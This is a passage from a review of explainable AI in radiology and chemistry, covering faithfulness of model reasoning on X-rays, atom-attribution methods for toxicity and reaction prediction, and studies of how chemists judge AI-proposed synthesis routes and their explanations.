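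The researchers then told the model to describe the visible features before deciding, and the share of covered images it declined to diagnose rose from 12% to 72%. This supports the idea that a reason written before the answer can be more closely tied to the image than one written afterwards. But a covered lesion is an unusually obvious problem, and the model still diagnosed 28% of these images even though the lesion was hidden.

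Even when a model writes out long reasoning before answering, its answer may not follow from that reasoning. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) tested five general-purpose AI models on 50 difficult cases and classified the errors in the models' written reasoning. The best model, GPT-5, scored 30%, compared with 45% for trainee radiologists and 83% for specialists. The models date from August 2025, so the scores are out of date. The types of error are more useful because some are easier for a reviewer to catch than others.

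In one case, GPT-5 reported many cysts in normal kidneys and missed the real problem, a swelling where the tube from the left kidney enters the bladder. A doctor who checked the kidneys would find the false statement, but nothing in the text would lead them to the swelling. In another case, the model correctly noted that the collarbone was raised, which pointed to an injury where it meets the shoulder blade, but diagnosed a dislocated shoulder joint. To catch this error, the doctor would have to know that a raised collarbone did not support that diagnosis.

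GPT-5 listed several signs of overinflated lungs in one chest X-ray, then concluded that the X-ray was normal. This kind of error is the easiest to catch because reviewers can see the contradiction without looking at the image. The contradiction is also direct evidence that the written observations did not determine the answer. Datta and colleagues give examples of each kind of error but no counts, so it is unclear how often reviewers would see such an obvious contradiction.

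More reasoning did not help much either. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to high increased accuracy from 25% to 26%, while the average response time rose from about 10 to 66 seconds.

### When an unfaithful explanation can still help

A radiologist could reasonably argue that faithfulness matters little when reading a particular X-ray. If the text mentions an opacity at the base of the right lung, the radiologist can look there. An opacity that is present is evidence of pneumonia whether or not the model used it, and if there is no opacity, the radiologist knows the text is wrong.

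This argument is good when the reader can see the evidence and the evidence nearly settles the question, as with a visible break in a bone. It is weaker when the evidence fits several diagnoses, as in the haemorrhage case from the 2024 experiment. It also fails when the explanation leaves out the important finding. If the AI reports that an X-ray is normal, there is no particular place to check, so the radiologist has to search the whole image as if there were no AI.

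To show the reader where to look, Arun and colleagues recommend training a separate model to outline or box the abnormality, which works better than a saliency map. They scored each method on how well it covered the diseased area without marking the rest, with 1 as a perfect score. For pneumothorax, the specialised model scored 0.404 and the best saliency method 0.224. For pneumonia, the scores were 0.596 and 0.519. A fixed mask, made by averaging the boxes from other patients' X-rays, scored 0.465 for pneumonia, higher than seven of the eight saliency methods, even though it didn't use the patient's image.

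XRAI, which scores whole regions of an image instead of single pixels, was the only method that beat the fixed mask. It was the best of the eight at locating both diseases, but it failed the weight test on both data sets. A doctor might find its maps useful for deciding where to look, but they would be a poor basis for judging the model. The specialised models avoid this confusion because their boxes mark suspected abnormalities and are not meant to explain another model's answer. Their main drawback is that someone has to mark the abnormality on thousands of X-rays to train them.

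Faithfulness matters more to a hospital deciding whether to buy or keep using an AI system, because the hospital needs to know what the system will do with future patients. The swap test used by Lotfinia and colleagues requires only the system's answers and a set of X-rays with known findings, so a hospital could run it on a commercial product without the model's weights or explanations.

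## What can highlighted atoms and written reasons tell a chemist?

Chemists can run a more controlled test than swapping X-rays, because they can change a single group in a molecule, predict how that should affect the reaction, and rerun the model. Researchers who did this found a model that gave a right answer for the wrong reason, and the highlighted atoms had shown them where to look. But highlights can change when someone writes the same molecule differently, and a written reason can describe the intended reaction well but omit another part of the molecule that would react first. None of this work measured whether explanations improved chemists' decisions.

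### Colouring atoms by masking them

In the simplest kind of atom attribution, the software runs the model on the whole molecule, runs it again with one atom or group masked, and colours that atom or group by how much the prediction changes.

Suppose a model estimates the probability that a compound causes mutations. The molecule is a benzene ring with a methyl group on one side and an epoxide on the other. An epoxide is a reactive three-membered ring of two carbons and an oxygen. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

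| Masked part | Predicted probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | |
| Epoxide oxygen | 0.35 | +0.55 |
| One carbon in the benzene ring | 0.84 | +0.06 |
| Methyl carbon | 0.92 | −0.02 |

The oxygen gets by far the strongest colour, as a toxicologist would expect. The methyl carbon's negative score means that the estimate rose slightly without it.

The method can fail when two groups interact. Suppose a second molecule has both an epoxide and a nitro group, and the model predicts mutations if either is present. The prediction is 0.95 for the whole molecule, 0.93 without the epoxide, 0.94 without the nitro group and 0.10 without both. The two groups score only 0.02 and 0.01, so the map leaves them pale, although together they account for 0.85 of the prediction. This could easily happen with real compounds. Khasanova and Tetko (2026) point out in *Benchmarking explainable AI methods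 for toxicophore detection and toxicity prediction* that one toxic group is generally enough to make a compound cause mutations. Masking atoms in pairs would catch some of these cases, but a molecule with 30 atoms has 435 pairs to test.

Masking can also count the same effect twice. Suppose a model's output is the smaller of two inputs, 0.4 and 0.6, much as the scarcer reactant limits how much product a reaction can give. Masking either input reduces the output to zero, so each scores 0.4, and the scores add up to twice the output.

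Integrated gradients, another common method, avoids double counting. It moves gradually from a blank input $x'$ to the real input $x$ and adds up how sensitive the output *F* is to each part along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores now add up to the difference between the outputs for the real and blank inputs. But in the example, the input that ends at 0.4 is the smaller one at every step, so it gets all the credit, although the output depends on both. Khasanova and Tetko describe the same weakness. Both methods' arithmetic is correct, but a chemist would draw different conclusions from their maps.

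Masking also produces an input that doesn't represent a real molecule. Khasanova and Tetko mask a character of the SMILES string by replacing the 64 numbers that represent it with zeros. The model may respond oddly to such an input, as the breast MRI model did to patches painted black.

### One molecule, several spellings

Ethanol can be written as the string CCO or OCC, depending on which end of the molecule comes first. Since the molecule is the same, a good explanation should highlight the same atoms either way.

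*Using test-time augmentation to investigate explainable AI* (Hartog, Krüger and colleagues, 2024) tested eight explanation methods on a toxicity model that reads molecules as SMILES strings. The explanations differed significantly between spellings of the same molecule. They varied about as much with randomised models, so some of the variation probably had little to do with what the model had learned. In his thesis, *Current Limitations of Text-based Molecular Representations for Machine Learning* (2025), Hartog attributes much of the variation between spellings to how software splits a string into pieces. He also found that the explanations varied in how well they matched structural alerts, the groups of atoms that experts associate with toxicity.

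A chemist can't tell from one coloured drawing whether the highlighted atoms would change if the same molecule were written differently. Software can easily check this by rewriting the molecule in many ways and comparing which atoms are highlighted.

Khasanova and Tetko offer a more favourable reading, although Tetko also worked on the 2024 study. They argue that explanation methods disagree mainly when the model is poor, and note that the transformer models in the earlier work had AUCs of only 0.64 to 0.72. To test this, they trained a more accurate model on 7,255 compounds with results from the Ames test, which checks whether a chemical causes mutations in bacteria. Its AUC was 0.85. They then applied five explanation methods and compared the resulting atom scores using cosine distance:

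$$\text{distance} = 1 - \cos\theta$$

Here θ is the angle between two lists of scores. If one method highlights a single atom and another highlights that atom and its neighbour equally, the distance is 1 − 0.71 = 0.29. If both highlight the same atoms in the same proportions, the distance is 0.

Integrated gradients and two related methods, GradientSHAP and DeepLIFT, agreed almost perfectly, with average distances between them of about 0.001 or less. Masking differed from them by about 0.02. Grad-CAM differed by about 0.18 because it spread its colour over neighbouring atoms.

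The researchers then made the model worse by randomly flipping between 5% and 50% of the training labels. Agreement generally weakened as the model became less accurate, and dropped sharply once the AUC fell to about 0.65. The decline was more gradual with another data set, on whether compounds pass from the blood into the brain, so an AUC of 0.65 is not a general safety limit.

These results support distrusting explanations of a poor model, but they don't show that explanations of a good model are right. GradientSHAP is a variation on integrated gradients, so the two should agree. More importantly, the three related methods gave similar explanations at every noise level. The labels carry no information about toxicity once half of them are randomly flipped, so these methods can agree about a model that has learned nothing useful.

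Khasanova and Tetko show three molecules with known toxic groups (an epoxide, a bromine on a carbon chain and a nitroso group) as evidence that the highlights make chemical sense. All five methods highlighted the toxic group in each molecule. Three examples are too few to show how often this happens. They also used only one standard spelling of each molecule, and even an accurate model's explanations might change with the spelling.

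Even a stable map that matches expert knowledge describes the model rather than the biology. *A review on advances in chemical compound toxicology prediction* states that high atom scores do not establish that those atoms cause the toxic effect.

### Right product, wrong reason

Kovács, McCorkindale and Lee (2021) made the most informative use of atom attribution on reactions in *Quantitative interpretation explains machine learning models for chemical reaction prediction*. They studied the Molecular Transformer, then a leading model for reaction prediction, which translates the SMILES of the starting materials into the SMILES of the product. They trained it on reactions from US patents.

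Nearly every atom matters when a model predicts a single product, because leaving out even a distant carbon would make the answer wrong. Kovács and colleagues therefore chose reactions with two plausible products and used integrated gradients to explain the difference between the products' predicted probabilities. They counted a group as important if it scored well above its equal share of that difference.

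One test was epoxidation, which adds an oxygen across a double bond between two carbons. If a molecule has two such bonds, the one with more carbon groups attached usually reacts faster. The model narrowly chose the right product, giving it a probability of 0.43 against about 0.41 for the wrong one. The two methyl groups that make the reacting bond react faster scored highly. The model also got two more examples from the literature right, one with a reagent that appeared only 14 times in the training data. This suggests it had learned the rule, though two examples are a small test.

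The second test was a Friedel–Crafts acylation, which attaches a carbon group to a benzene ring. A fluorine atom already on the ring steers the new group mainly to the opposite side, the para position. The model predicted this position correctly, but the fluorine scored low and the reagent scored much higher.

A chemist would find that suspicious. To follow it up, Kovács and colleagues replaced the fluorine with groups that steer the reaction to the meta position, two places round the ring. The model still predicted the para product. Para products were so common in the training data that always predicting them would have been right for 98% of these reactions.

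To confirm the cause, the researchers trained new models on artificial reactions. A model trained on equal numbers of para and meta products learned to predict both. A model trained on 3,000 para and 30 meta examples never predicted a meta product, even on a test set where half the products were meta.

The atom scores suggested a problem, and changing the molecule proved it. But in one altered molecule, an amide group correctly counted in favour of the meta product, and the model still predicted para. A chemist who looked only at the amide's colour might have wrongly concluded that the model understood the reaction.

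### Finding the training examples behind a prediction

Kovács and colleagues also searched for the training reactions closest to a new one in the model's internal representation. They averaged the representation of each reaction into a list of 256 numbers, then measured the distance between lists. A chemist may find the retrieved reactions easier to judge than atom colours, because they are real reactions described in patents.

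Looking at the closest training reactions helped explain a mistake on a Diels–Alder reaction, a standard way of building a six-membered ring. The model predicted an obviously wrong product and gave the real possibilities a probability of zero. Of the three closest training reactions, one was an error in the data and the other two formed carbon–carbon bonds by a different mechanism. The researchers then searched the whole data set and found only seven reactions that fitted the Diels–Alder pattern. The model therefore had very few examples to learn from, which a map of the input atoms would not have shown.

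The search for similar reactions also showed that many test reactions were very similar to reactions in the training data, often because a patent covers a series of related molecules. When Kovács and colleagues limited how similar the test products could be to the training products, accuracy fell sharply. In the table, similarity runs from 0 for molecules that share no features to 1 for molecules with identical features.

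| Limit on similarity to training products | Molecular Transformer | Graph model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 85.6% |
| Below 0.6 | 80.9% | 75.9% |
| Below 0.4 | 74.6% | 69.3% |

The graph model represents molecules as atoms joined by bonds rather than as text. *A graph-convolutional neural network model for the prediction of chemical reactivity*, which introduced the model, describes it as considering the variables much as a human does. The graph model's accuracy fell about as far as the Molecular Transformer's. This drop doesn't refute the description, because Kovács and colleagues did not test the graph model by swapping groups. A similar test is needed to check the description.

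Later work has tried to explain the change from starting materials to product as well as the input. *An explainability framework for deep learning on chemical reactions* presents a method for enzyme-catalysed reactions that draws its explanation directly on the reaction, so researchers can look for mistakes and biases in the data.

Shen, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Steering Beyond Endpoint Alignment in Chemical Reaction Models* that input scores are useful but do not fully capture the transformation. Their model turns a molecule into a set of numbers, shifts those numbers, and converts the result into the predicted molecule. They split the shift into a part that points towards the recorded answer and a remainder. In retrosynthesis, the first part alone gave the recorded starting materials in only 10% of cases, while the remainder alone gave them in 63.0%, close to the 64.4%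 for the full shift. The researchers acknowledge that the size of this gap depends partly on how they define the direction of the answer. Because the method needs the recorded answer, developers can use it to audit a model, but a chemist cannot use it on a new target.

### How Retro-Expert produces a written reason

A chemist given only atom scores still has to work out why an atom matters. *Retro-Expert* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a retrosynthesis system that gives written reasons for its output.

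Specialised models first suggest the type of reaction, the atoms where it happens and four sets of possible starting materials. A language model then discusses these suggestions in writing and either chooses one of the four sets or proposes a new one. In a published example, it rejects a candidate because of the "absence of a clear bromomethyl group", which a chemist can check in seconds.

During training, the language model earns a reward for its reasoning as well as its answer:

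$$r = 1.5\,(r_{\text{type}} + r_{\text{site}} + r_{\text{candidate}}) + 1.0\,r_{\text{answer}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{format}}$$

Each term in the brackets is 1 if the text contains the correct information for that step and 0 otherwise. This reward ties the text to the facts more firmly than the one for the chest X-ray reasoning model, which did not cover the steps. But it covers only the reaction type, site and starting materials. If the text names those correctly, a false sentence about why a rival reaction would fail does not lower the reward.

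The text also doesn't show where the suggestions came from. The system's accuracy was 70.3% when it had the four candidates, the reaction type and the site, but 29.1% when it had the candidates without the type or site. Those hints come from models that give no reasons, so the written argument starts from unexplained conclusions.

### Did the written reasons raise chemists' trust?

Li and colleagues write that their system, Retro-Expert, significantly enhances chemists' trust, but they did not measure trust. Three people with experience in synthetic organic chemistry scored its written reasons from 1 to 5, and Li and colleagues compared the scores with those for Qwen2.5-7B, the language model they trained to make Retro-Expert.

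| Quality scored | Qwen2.5-7B | Retro-Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the mechanism | 3.21 | 4.17 |
| Factual correctness | 2.89 | 3.69 |
| Logical consistency | 3.87 | 4.23 |

Retro-Expert's reasons scored better on all three measures, but they were weakest on factual accuracy. A score of 3 meant minor errors and 4 meant essentially no errors, so the average of 3.69 implies that many of the texts contained at least a small mistake. Li and colleagues do not state how many texts the evaluators read.

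The evaluators saw the correct reaction before they scored each text. That is a sensible way to check facts, but a chemist reviewing a new route has no known correct reaction to compare it with. The evaluators did not accept or reject any routes, and Li and colleagues do not separate the scores for right and wrong predictions. The results therefore can't show whether the reasons help chemists notice a bad route or make the bad route more convincing.

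The logical consistency scores give reason to worry about the second possibility. Qwen2.5-7B found the recorded starting materials in at most 37.6% of cases, even with the specialised models' suggestions. Its reasoning still scored 3.87 for logic, close to the 4 that the scale defined as "largely fluent and natural", so a text can evidently read well when the chemistry is wrong.

The researchers also ran two of Retro-Expert's proposed reactions in the laboratory, and both worked, with yields of 79% and 59%. These results are much stronger evidence that the two proposals were sound than a rating would be. They do not test the written reasons, since a reaction can work even if the explanation for it is wrong.

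Li and colleagues report that Retro-Expert can fail when a molecule has several similar reactive sites. A chemist would particularly want a reliable reason in such cases.

### When the wrong site reacts

A proposed step has a selectivity problem if the reagent would attack the wrong part of the molecule, or several parts at once.

In *SureRoute*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues measured how often programs propose such steps. The researchers all work at XtalPi, and SureRoute is the company's product. They collected 350 target molecules from industrial projects, and XtalPi chemists checked whether each program's first suggestion had competing reactive sites or an implausible mechanism.

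| Program | First suggestions that failed the check |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.9% |
| Seven specialised models | 14.3% to 19.7% |
| SureRoute | 4.6% |

The first three are general-purpose language models. Claude's 18.9% is slightly better than the worst specialised result, although Zhou and colleagues write that the general-purpose models did worse than every specialised one.

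SureRoute combines suggestions from several models and moves down those that break its chemical rules. If it finds a published route to the same target, it puts that route first. Looking up published routes is reasonable in a laboratory, but it means the 4.6% does not come from better chemical judgement alone. The targets and the rule checker's details are also internal to the company, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the comparison. Zhou and colleagues also report that the checker cuts other programs' failures to nearly zero, but that count includes only failures the checker can detect.

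Their worked examples are more persuasive, because any organic chemist can assess them. One target contains a carboxylic acid next to an ether (an oxygen joining two carbon groups). The obvious plan is to make the ether last, by using a base to help a phenol (an OH group on a benzene ring) react with a bromide. The atoms balance and the step looks like a textbook ether synthesis, but it gives an ester, because the acid loses its hydrogen to the base more readily than the phenol does and reacts with the bromide first. The published route makes the ether earlier, while the acid is protected as an ester, and releases the acid at the end.

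All seven specialised models and two of the three language models suggested the flawed step. Claude suggested making the acid by oxidising an aldehyde, which would avoid the problem. Its suggestion was scored as a miss because it was not the recorded route.

In another example, a ring carries two chlorine atoms, and the plan is to replace one of them. The other is more reactive, so the reaction would mainly give the wrong isomer. All seven specialised models and Claude made this mistake. Agreement between several programs therefore doesn't confirm that a plan will work, since they may have learned the same errors from similar data.

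Zhou and colleagues did not score written reasons, but the ether example shows how one could mislead. A written reason might correctly describe the phenol's oxygen attacking the carbon next to the bromine, and a map might highlight exactly those atoms, but neither would point out the acid, which is the problem. To find it, the chemist has to look at the parts of the molecule that the explanation leaves out.

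### Which checks become easier?

An explanation can save time in checking the reacting site. Once a map or sentence identifies the site, the chemist can ask whether it should react and whether anything else in the molecule would react faster. In the Friedel–Crafts example, the low score for fluorine was useful because chemists know that fluorine controls where the reaction occurs.

Chemists can also check precedent more easily if the program shows similar known reactions. They can see whether those reactions involve the same kind of step, which the closest matches for the Diels–Alder reaction did not. A close match is good evidence only if the known molecule had the same competing groups. Even many successful ether syntheses would be weak evidence for a target with an unprotected acid if none of the known molecules had one.

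A chemist can learn little about yield from either kind of explanation. The model's probability for a product is its confidence in that answer, so the 0.43 for the epoxide does not predict a 43% yield. The patent data that Kovács and colleagues used contain no failed reactions, and every combination of reagents in them leads to a definite product. In a real flask, the reagents may give a mixture or not react. A model trained on such data has no examples of either outcome to learn from.

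Reaction conditions are a similar gap. Software that extracts reactions from patents often loses details such as the temperature, and the model has no information about whether the chemist wants a few milligrams for a first test or kilograms for production. Kovács and colleagues suggest filling in missing conditions from the patents behind the most similar training reactions. That gives the chemist a starting point, but they won't know the yield or side products for the new molecule until someone runs the reaction.

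## What happens when chemists review syntheses proposed by AI?

No published experiment seems to have compared how chemists accept or reject AI proposals when shown a written reason, highlighted atoms, both or neither. The closest study compared chemists planning syntheses with an AI system and with their usual tools. They worked faster and felt more confident with the system, but experts did not rate the routes they planned with it as significantly more reasonable. In other studies, chemists judged proposals that came without explanations, or rated explanations without accepting or rejecting proposals.

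### Eighteen chemists plan routes with RetroLens

In interviews for *RetroLens* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2023), one chemist described making a poor choice at the second step of a long synthesis and noticing it only at the tenth. Shi and colleagues built a system that divides the planning between the chemist and an AI. If a molecule contains a ring of more than 12 atoms, the chemist has to break it down by hand, because AI programs usually handle such molecules badly. For other molecules, the system fetches complete routes from IBM RXN, a retrosynthesis program, and the chemist can adopt one or continue by hand.

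A second tool helps when a route fails. The chemist marks the molecules that are unusable, for example because they are too expensive, and the system lists the earlier steps that may have caused the problem. It ranks these steps by adding up their values on several criteria, such as how much of the route the chemist would have to redo:

$$\text{score}(S) = \sum_y w_y\, v_S^{(y)}$$

Here *v* is the value of step *S* on criterion *y*, and *w* is the weight the chemist gives that criterion. Suppose the chemist gives the amount of rework and confidence in the step a weight of 0.5 each. A step with values of 0.2 and 0.6 scores 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. The system lists it ahead of a step with values of 0.5 and 0.7, which scores 0.6, because steps with low scores are the most worth revising.

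The only explanations the system gives the chemist are a confidence value for each AI route and the criterion values for each suggested revision. It doesn't give written reasons or highlight atoms.

The system's confidence in a step the chemist planned by hand is also less informative than it seems. To calculate it, the system searches about a million patent reactions for molecules similar to the proposed starting materials, then averages the similarities that are above 0.8. The result must therefore lie between 0.8 and 1 whenever the search finds a match for every starting material, even if the starting materials would never react with each other. But Shi and colleagues describe such values as quantitative evidence that a step is sound, and one novice said that they helped to quantify the quality of a route.

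### Faster and more confident, but were the routes better?

Of the 18 chemistry researchers who took part, eight rated themselves as novices at this kind of planning, eight as knowledgeable and two as expert. Each had up to an hour to plan a route to each of three natural products with possible anticancer effects. They planned one route with their usual tools, one with the AI routes and one with the AI routes and the revision tool. The order and the pairing of molecules with tools varied across participants. The usual tools could include other AI programs, so the study did not strictly compare planning with and without AI.

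| Outcome | Source | Full system compared with usual tools |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | Video recordings | Shorter |
| Number of routes explored | Video recordings | Higher |
| Completeness of the final route | Ratings by two experts | Higher |
| Reasonableness of the final route | Ratings by two experts | No significant difference |
| Confidence in the final route | Questionnaire | Higher |
| Mental effort | Questionnaire | Lower |

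The two experts each had more than ten years of research experience and did not know which tools had produced each route. They judged a route's reasonableness by whether it followed known reaction rules, fitted their own laboratory experience and avoided problems such as poor selectivity. Completeness is a weaker sign of quality, because a program can make a route more complete by filling in the remaining steps down to available starting materials, whether or not those steps would work.

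The ratings for reasonableness were fairly low with all three sets of tools. Shi and colleagues suggest that the experts were cautious because nobody had tried the routes in a laboratory. With only 18 participants, the study could have missed a moderate improvement, but it found clear gains in confidence without a clear gain in quality to justify them. The researchers note that confidence influences which routes chemists go on to try.

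The completeness result also warrants some caution. The paper reports the same test statistic, 22.81, for completeness and for the number of routes explored, probably because of a copying error in one of the two places. It also gives no measure of how closely the two experts agreed.

When the AI returned a successful route, 11 of the 18 participants usually went straight to choosing among its routes without analysing the molecule themselves. Shi and colleagues treat this as a tendency towards over-reliance. It may have been, but the system is meant to handle the easier molecules, and the researchers did not count how often people accepted a bad route. One participant said she had started steering her plans towards molecules the AI could handle, and that this sometimes made her own part of the route worse.

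The AI's failures were also hard to interpret. Seven participants said that failed AI routes alerted them early to mistakes in their own steps. Another participant rechecked her own steps after a failure and found that the molecule was too complex for the AI. Novices seemed especially likely to blame themselves, and one said he thought the AI would never do worse than he would.

An explanation might have helped here. A chemist could act on it if told that the program had found no reaction for making a particular bond, or that its training data contained few similar ring systems. But the experiment can't show whether the confidence values helped, because no one received the AI's routes without them.

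### Chemists preferred an AI's suggestions to recorded reactions

Most other studies gave chemists no explanation and asked what they thought of the proposed reaction. The most careful of these studies is *Chemist-aligned retrosynthesis by ensembling diverse inductive bias models* (Maziarz, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced RetroChimera. RetroChimera combines the suggestions of two models. One edits the target molecule using known reaction patterns, and the other writes out the starting materials from scratch.

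Nine organic chemists with doctorates took part, four from Microsoft, where several of the researchers work, and five from large drug companies. In each of 599 comparisons, a chemist saw two ways of making the same molecule, in random order and unlabeled by source, and judged which was better. The options came from several models and a database of recorded reactions. When RetroChimera's first suggestion differed from the recorded reaction, the chemists preferred the suggestion about 64% of the time.

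The researchers also included 46 pairs with suggestions from a deliberately crude program. The chemists rejected the crude suggestions more than 93% of the time, so they were evidently paying attention.

The 64% includes ties, so it does not mean that chemists chose the AI's suggestion in 64% of pairs. If a chemist considered both reactions good or both bad, the researchers counted half a win for each. For example, if chemists preferred the AI's suggestion in 40% of pairs, the recorded reaction in 12% and neither in 48%, the AI's win rate would be 40 + 24 = 64%. This example is simplified, because the researchers calculated the actual figure with a statistical model fitted to all the comparisons.

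Maziarz and colleagues report that chemists preferred RetroChimera's predictions to reactions that the researchers had kept out of its training data. They describe these reactions as ones the model was trained on. Both sets came from the same commercial database, Pistachio, so the difference is small, but the test was fairer than their description suggests.

Some of the preference reflects mistakes in the database. In several published examples, the recorded reaction probably gives the wrong three-dimensional arrangement of atoms. In another, the record does not specify which reagent supplies a methyl group, while the model's version specifies methyl iodide. The chemists preferred the model's version each time, so they could spot such errors without an explanation, at least when a better version was next to the flawed one.

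The chemists' preference is weaker evidence that the model's suggestions would work. A correctly recorded reaction has worked at least once, while nobody ran the model's alternatives for this comparison. Chemists might reasonably prefer a familiar-looking step that would fail over a strange-looking one that had worked. The study tested only outputs. Maziarz and colleagues do not report how often two chemists agreed on the same pair.

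### Seven questions for every reaction

RetroChimera looked less reliable when another group of chemists examined whole routes. *Trustworthy Retrosynthesis* (Sadowski, Radusinović and colleagues, 2025) tested it and several other programs on 32 new drug-like molecules. The researchers work at Molecule.one, which develops its own retrosynthesis system, RetroTrim. RetroChimera found routes for most of the molecules, and many were sound. But it failed on more than a quarter of the molecules, often because the route contained a reaction that the chemists considered nonsensical.

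The chemists, all with doctoral-level training, checked each reaction for seven kinds of problem, in a fixed order:

| Label | What the chemist looks for | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Reactants mismatch | Part of the product that comes from nowhere | A whole ring has no source in the starting materials |
| Unstable | A molecule that no one could isolate | A starting material would instantly rearrange into a phenol |
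| Magic | A change with no plausible mechanism | A carbon chain changes length |
| One pot | Several reactions presented as one | A protecting group comes off and a new group goes on |
| Reactivity | Starting materials that are unlikely to react | Bulky groups block the reacting site |
| Functional group incompatibility | Another group that would react first | The conditions for removing a methyl group would also damage a sulfonyl chloride |
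| Selectivity | Several possible products | A reagent meant to replace one of three identical OH groups would replace all three |

They also rated the reaction as "Safe bet", "Worthwhile", "Rather not" or "Nonsense". A route received the rating of its worst reaction, since one impossible step ruins the whole route.

That rule helps to explain why the same program could do well in one study and poorly in the other. If 95% of a program's suggested steps were sound and mistakes occurred independently, only 66% (0.95⁸) of its eight-step routes would be free of bad steps. Chemists in the blind comparison also had to choose the better of two reactions, so a suggestion could win without being good. And Molecule.one had chosen targets unlike any molecule in the published literature, and all such programs are more likely to fail on those.

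RetroTrim was the only system that proposed no nonsensical reactions for these targets, and it found the largest number of routes without problems. As with SureRoute, the product that did best belonged to the company that ran the test. Sadowski and colleagues do not state how many chemists rated the reactions, whether the chemists knew which program had proposed each route, or how often they gave the same reaction the same label.

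Agreement between chemists matters because some of the labels depend on judgement. A missing ring is easy to see, but two competent chemists could disagree about whether crowding around an atom makes a reaction risky or merely slow. When the researchers used more than 4,500 labelled reactions to test their filtering software, they left out those rated "Worthwhile" because chemists' confidence in them was uncertain. This made the test cleaner, but it removed many of the cases in which a reviewer would most want help.

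The protocol tests only the programs' outputs, but the chemists' notes show what a useful explanation might contain. For one reaction, a chemist noted that a bromine elsewhere in the molecule would probably react more readily than the intended ester. A text explanation for the flawed ether synthesis would need a similar warning about the competing acid. Most AI explanations give reasons for the proposed reaction, whereas the chemists identified what could go wrong with it.

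According to Sadowski and colleagues, chemists in an earlier double-blind experiment, in 2018, considered computer-generated routes as good as published ones or better. But the experiment covered only nine targets and recorded the chemists' preferences, so it could not show how many routes contained a serious mistake.

### When chemists rate the explanations

A few studies asked chemists about explanations, but not about whether to accept the output. *Extracting human interpretable structure-property relationships in chemistry* (2023) is the most similar to the surveys of doctors that compared text with saliency maps. Three expert chemists scored explanations of how molecular structure affects a property. For each of five tasks, they saw a text from XpertAI, a text from ChatGPT, and a SHAP plot, which shows how much each feature contributed to a model's prediction. XpertAI combines this kind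 of feature analysis with a language model, so its text refers to the particular data set.

The chemists considered XpertAI's texts more specific to the task but gave ChatGPT's texts higher scores for accuracy. The researchers argue that experts can confirm general scientific statements more easily than claims about one data set. That is plausible, and it means a more general text could score higher for accuracy while revealing less about the model.

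The researchers also asked Claude, a language model, to compare the two kinds of text. This is cheaper than recruiting chemists, but a language model may also favour familiar general statements. The study did not test text and plot together, and 15 explanations are too few to rank the formats with any confidence.

*Fragment-Wise Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks via Molecule Decomposition and Contribution Analysis* (2025) tested highlighted atoms rather than text explanations. Participants with at least a master's degree in chemistry answered 19 questions about which highlights best explained a compound's solubility. The choices included random highlights as a control. The chemists favoured SEAL, the researchers' own method, which works with fragments of molecules.

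The random highlights were a good precaution, because they show whether participants were choosing on chemical grounds. But the test measures plausibility rather than faithfulness to the model, because highlights do better when they match what chemists already believe about solubility.

### Do chemists agree on the right explanation?

It is hard to tell whether an AI's explanation of a chemical effect is right if experts can't agree on the cause. *ChemExplain* (2026), a test for AI models, provides a rare measure of agreement among chemists. Each question shows a chemical structure and an observed effect, followed by four explanations. All four refer to features visible in the structure, and the task is to choose the one mainly responsible for the effect. At least five of eight experts chose the labelled answer on 94.0% of the questions, without seeing the paper that the answer came from.

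That is much better than guessing. If the experts had picked at random from four options, at least five of the eight would have chosen the labelled answer on only about 3% of questions. But a majority of five leaves three who disagree, so as few as 0.94 × 5/8 = 59% of individual answers could have matched the label. The true figure is presumably higher, but we can't tell from the majority figure alone how often a single reviewer would be right.

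The results for AI models are relevant to written reasons. GPT-5.4 made 80% to 90% fewer mistakes in reading the structure and in chemical knowledge than ChemVLM, an older, less capable model specialised in chemistry. It made only 38% fewer mistakes in choosing the responsible feature. Some mistakes in choosing the feature remained even when the researchers supplied the structure and the relevant chemistry.

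As models improve, a larger share of their wrong explanations may describe real features of the molecule and state true chemical facts, but name the wrong cause. A chemist who checks each statement separately would find nothing false. To catch the mistake, the chemist has to compare the explanation with the alternatives. The experts in this test did that, but they did not have to accept or reject a synthesis, so the high agreement might not carry over to that decision.

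### Written assessments of whole routes

Retrosynthesis programs can produce more routes than chemists want to read, so written assessments might be most useful for sorting them. *Chemical reasoning in LLMs unlocks steerable synthesis planning and reaction mechanism elucidation* (Bran, Neukomm and colleagues, 2025) describes Synthegy, a system built for this. The chemist types a request, such as forming a particular ring early in the synthesis. Ordinary search software finds the routes, and a language model comments on the reactions in each one and scores how well the route meets the request.

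In one published example, the request is for early formation of an imidazole, a five-membered ring containing two nitrogens. The model gives the route 9 out of 10, with the explanation that the ring forms in the fourth step, which is relatively early. A chemist can check the explanation quickly by looking at that step.

Bran and colleagues checked the language models' scores against those from small programs, each written to calculate how well a route met a particular request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, while the much smaller GPT-4o-mini did no better than chance. On the hardest target, with routes of up to 50 reactions, most models had trouble telling suitable routes from unsuitable ones. They sometimes treated several reactions as a group and missed details, or lost track of where a reaction came in the route. These models are well over a year old, so current ones may make such mistakes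 less often.

The comparison tests only the score, not the written reasons for it. A model could give the right score with a faulty analysis, or describe all the steps correctly but weigh them badly.

The score also measures only how well a route fits the request, while a reviewer must judge whether the chemistry would work. A route can form the ring early, as requested, through a reaction that would not work. This does little harm if chemists use the scores only to decide which routes to read first. But someone who sees "9/10" beside a fluent chemical commentary could easily mistake it for a judgement of the whole route.

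### Expert review of possible mutagens

In drug development, chemists and toxicologists routinely review computer predictions that come with explanations, although the predictions concern toxicity rather than synthesis. Medicines contain traces of impurities from manufacturing, and some could cause mutations. Under ICH M7, an international guideline for drug companies and regulators, a company can assess an untested impurity with two kinds of software, one that applies rules written by experts and one that makes statistical predictions from past test results. If neither finds a reason for concern, the company can treat the impurity as non-mutagenic without running an Ames test. An expert can also review the predictions, which is particularly useful when the two programs disagree or one gives no clear answer.

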